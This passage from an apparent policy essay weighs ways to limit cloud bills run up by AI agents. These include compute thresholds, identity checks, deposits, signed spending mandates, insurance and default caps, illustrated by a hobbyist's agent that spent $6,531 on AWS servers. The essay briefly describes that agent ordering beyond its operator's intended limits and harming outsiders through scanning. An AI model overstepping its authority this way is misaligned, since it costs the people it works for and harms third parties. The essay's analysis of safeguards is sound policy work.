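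Rules aimed at large training runs wouldn't have applied to that hobbyist either. The revoked US order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 computing operations, and the EU's AI Act applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25. Suppose the DN42 operator had spent the $6,531 on AI chips at $3 an hour, and each chip had performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The money would have bought about 2,180 chip-hours, or 3 × 10^21 operations. At the same price and speed, reaching the EU threshold would cost about $21 million, and reaching the US one about $208 million.

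The DN42 agent wasn't training anything, so even a much lower threshold would have missed it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the American, European and British regimes and found that none imposes obligations on the computing used to run a finished model. The identity checks in the US proposal, by contrast, would apply when a foreign customer opens an account, whatever its size. They would cover a Canadian hobbyist with five servers but not an American one.

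Verifying every customer's identity would not have reduced the DN42 operator's bill. AWS already had the operator's account details and payment card, and knowing who a customer is doesn't limit what their agent spends. When someone hijacks an account, the verified name is the victim's. Identity checks help mainly after an outsider has been harmed, when a court or the police need to find the operator. They may also discourage people from opening accounts under false names to attack others.

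Cloud providers' checks on customers are easier to evade than a bank's. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that a customer refused by one provider can split the work among several, some in other countries. Calls to a model are even harder to check, because programs send huge numbers of them and each is tiny.

The other objection to identity checks is privacy. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, list these checks among the options for governing the cloud, but note that critics consider them incompatible with privacy law. A small host would have to store copies of its customers' passports, which would be a target for thieves. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Private Again*, see a benefit in anonymous buying by agents, because a shop can't discriminate against a buyer it can't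 identify. They want the law to control abuse without forcing people to identify themselves.

A deposit would serve some of the same purposes as an identity check. If an unidentified customer had to leave $500 with the provider, the provider could use the money to cover unpaid charges or compensate a victim. That amount would discourage many small-time abusers, but it would also shut out people with little money.

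Providers could also monitor usage instead of checking identities. Their billing records already show how many hours a customer uses each type of hardware, and Ansari describes a proposal to trigger warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold without looking at the customer's data. The same method would have caught the DN42 servers if the threshold had been in dollars or outgoing traffic. The regulators who have discussed it so far want to find people training dangerous models, so they have had no reason to set a threshold low enough to catch servers like these.

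### Signed spending mandates

A spending mandate is a digital document in which a person states what an agent may buy, for how much and until when. The person signs it with a secret key that the agent doesn't have. The agent presents it with each order, and the seller checks the signature and the limits before accepting.

In September 2025, Google announced a standard of this kind, the Agent Payments Protocol, with more than 60 other companies. For a purchase made while the user is away, the user signs the conditions in advance, such as buying two concert tickets for under $200 as soon as they go on sale. Payment companies and shops can keep the signed document as evidence of what the user approved.

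A mandate for the DN42 job might have allowed up to five servers, for at most 24 hours and $400 in total. It could be as useful legally as technically. If AWS had received the mandate and still accepted an order for a second set of servers, it would have known that the agent was exceeding its authority. The operator could then argue that the extra orders were unauthorised, which is very hard when the agent holds an unlimited key.

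These standards suit purchases with a fixed price, such as concert tickets, but a rented server doesn't have one. The cloud provider would have to reserve money against the mandate for a few hours at a time. It would also need a shared record of what the agent had already spent, or the agent could present the same $400 mandate ten times.

A limit on the payment card doesn't limit what the operator owes. Mukherjee and Chang describe agents that pay with single-use virtual cards, and an operator could cap such a card at $100. If AWS then tried to collect $6,531, the payment would fail, but the operator would still owe the money. A mandate therefore has to limit what the agent can order, before the debt exists.

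Using mandates is voluntary, and nobody has published evidence that they reduce overspending in the cloud. Sellers have little reason to accept a document that limits what they can sell unless it protects them from disputes. A law could provide that protection by making a valid mandate conclusive proof that the customer owes the amount it covers and nothing above it.

### Insurance

Some cyber-insurance policies reimburse companies when a criminal runs up charges on their cloud or telephone accounts. These policies generally require a theft, so they would not cover charges from a runaway agent with a valid key. Specialist insurers have begun to cover losses caused by AI systems' mistakes, while some large insurers sought permission in 2025 to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

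Insurance makes little sense for the hobbyist in the example above. A 1 percent yearly chance of losing $6,500 gives an expected loss of $65 a year. If the insurer added 50 percent for costs and profit, the premium would be nearly $100 a year, which may be more than the hobbyist pays for the servers. A default cap would remove most of the risk for a few dollars.

Insurance suits a company with a large budget and a need to leave agents unattended. An insurer could enforce good practice without a regulator by offering lower premiums to customers with spending caps, narrow permissions and someone on call. But insurers set premiums from past losses, and there are few reliable records of what runaway agents have cost. One insurer might also have to pay for many losses at once if a faulty model update made thousands of agents repeat their purchases on the same night.

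Insurance is more useful for outsiders, who may win a claim against an operator with no money. Most countries require drivers to carry liability insurance for this reason. Requiring it of everyone who runs an agent would be disproportionate, since most agents only write code or book restaurants. The requirement would be easier to justify for operators who let agents rent large amounts of network capacity, and the provider could check that they were insured before raising their quota.

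### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

Economists who study liability often recommend placing a loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. The table gives estimates of what the DN42 operator would have owed on the original $6,531 bill under each option, with the agent spending $272 an hour.

| Option | Who has to act | What the operator would have owed |
|---|---|---|
| Default cap of $100 on the bill | Provider | $100 |
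| Default cap of $100 on usage, 8 to 12 hours late | Provider | $2,300 to $3,400 |
| Prepayment of $100, with no top-ups | Customer and provider | $100, if the provider absorbs the overrun |
| Consent to higher limits | Provider | $6,531 |
| Costs shown within an hour | Provider, then customer | $370 if awake, $2,300 if asleep for seven hours |
| Customer pays $500 and half the rest | Provider and customer | $3,516 |
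| Identity checks | Provider | $6,531 |
| Mandate for $400 | Customer, then provider | $400 |
| Insurance with a $500 excess | Customer and insurer | $500 after the insurer pays, plus premiums |

The cheapest arrangement is for the customer to choose a spending cap and the provider to enforce it. The customer is best placed to judge how much a job is worth, since AWS can't tell whether $6,531 of scanning is a disaster or a bargain. But the provider can measure and stop spending far more cheaply than its customers. Suppose 100,000 small customers each spent four hours building their own shutoff, at $25 an hour. That would cost $10 million, and their tools would still depend on the provider's slow data. If a large provider could build one good cap for $5 million, it would halve the cost and protect people who would never have built anything.

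A small host can't spread the cost the same way. For a host with 5,000 customers, a $5 million system would cost $1,000 per customer. One phone company told BEREC that building the roaming limit took a substantial part of its development resources for a year. Another stopped selling data roaming to prepaid customers because the system cost too much. A law could let small hosts simply forgo charges above the cap, as some phone companies did.

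The answer changes when a key is stolen, because the customer can usually protect a key more easily than the provider can detect its misuse. That is a reason to leave the customer with part of the loss. The reasoning fails when the provider has made an old, harmless key dangerous, as Google did with its Maps keys. Only Google could easily have prevented that, by leaving existing keys as they were.

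The options for limiting a bill do little to protect outsiders, because an attack can cost the attacker almost nothing. The operator could have prevented the harm most easily, by setting a sensible scan rate. Once an outsider has sent a good report and the operator isn't answering, the provider can most easily stop the harm.

### The case against a mandate

The best argument against a law is that providers have begun to fix the problem without one. Google launched Spend Caps in July 2026. On 16 September, AWS announced monthly spend limits that pause a project for the rest of the month. Willison sees this as a sign of a trend. Competition may push more providers to add caps. Willison knows of people who refuse to use AWS for personal projects because they fear a ruinous bill, and he hopes that agents will learn to recommend providers with firm caps.

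A law could also lock in the wrong design. The roaming rules relied on phone companies reaching customers by text message, but within a year companies told BEREC that a popular tablet couldn't receive texts. The companies asked for a rule that set the goal and let them choose the method. Cloud services change faster than phone contracts, and a badly designed cap could have shut down thousands of businesses during AWS's billing error in July.

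But the new caps are optional and partial. Google's did not cover ordinary servers at launch, and AWS was still offering its limits to only some customers when Willison wrote in October. Competition also puts little pressure on providers. When a customer who pays $15 a month leaves, AWS loses $180 a year, which is less than it can earn from a runaway agent in an hour.

The phone companies' record also supports a mandate. In September 2009, six months before the roaming deadline, only a few had built any part of a spending limit. A year later, nearly all had one. They moved that fast partly by giving other projects lower priority, and one company said a project of this size needed at least one to two years.

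A regulator that isn't ready to require spending caps could start by making each provider disclose, before a customer enters a card number, whether it offers a firm cap, which services the cap covers, how late the cap can take effect, and who pays for charges incurred during the delay. Disclosure would cost providers very little, and if competition can solve the problem, it would help.
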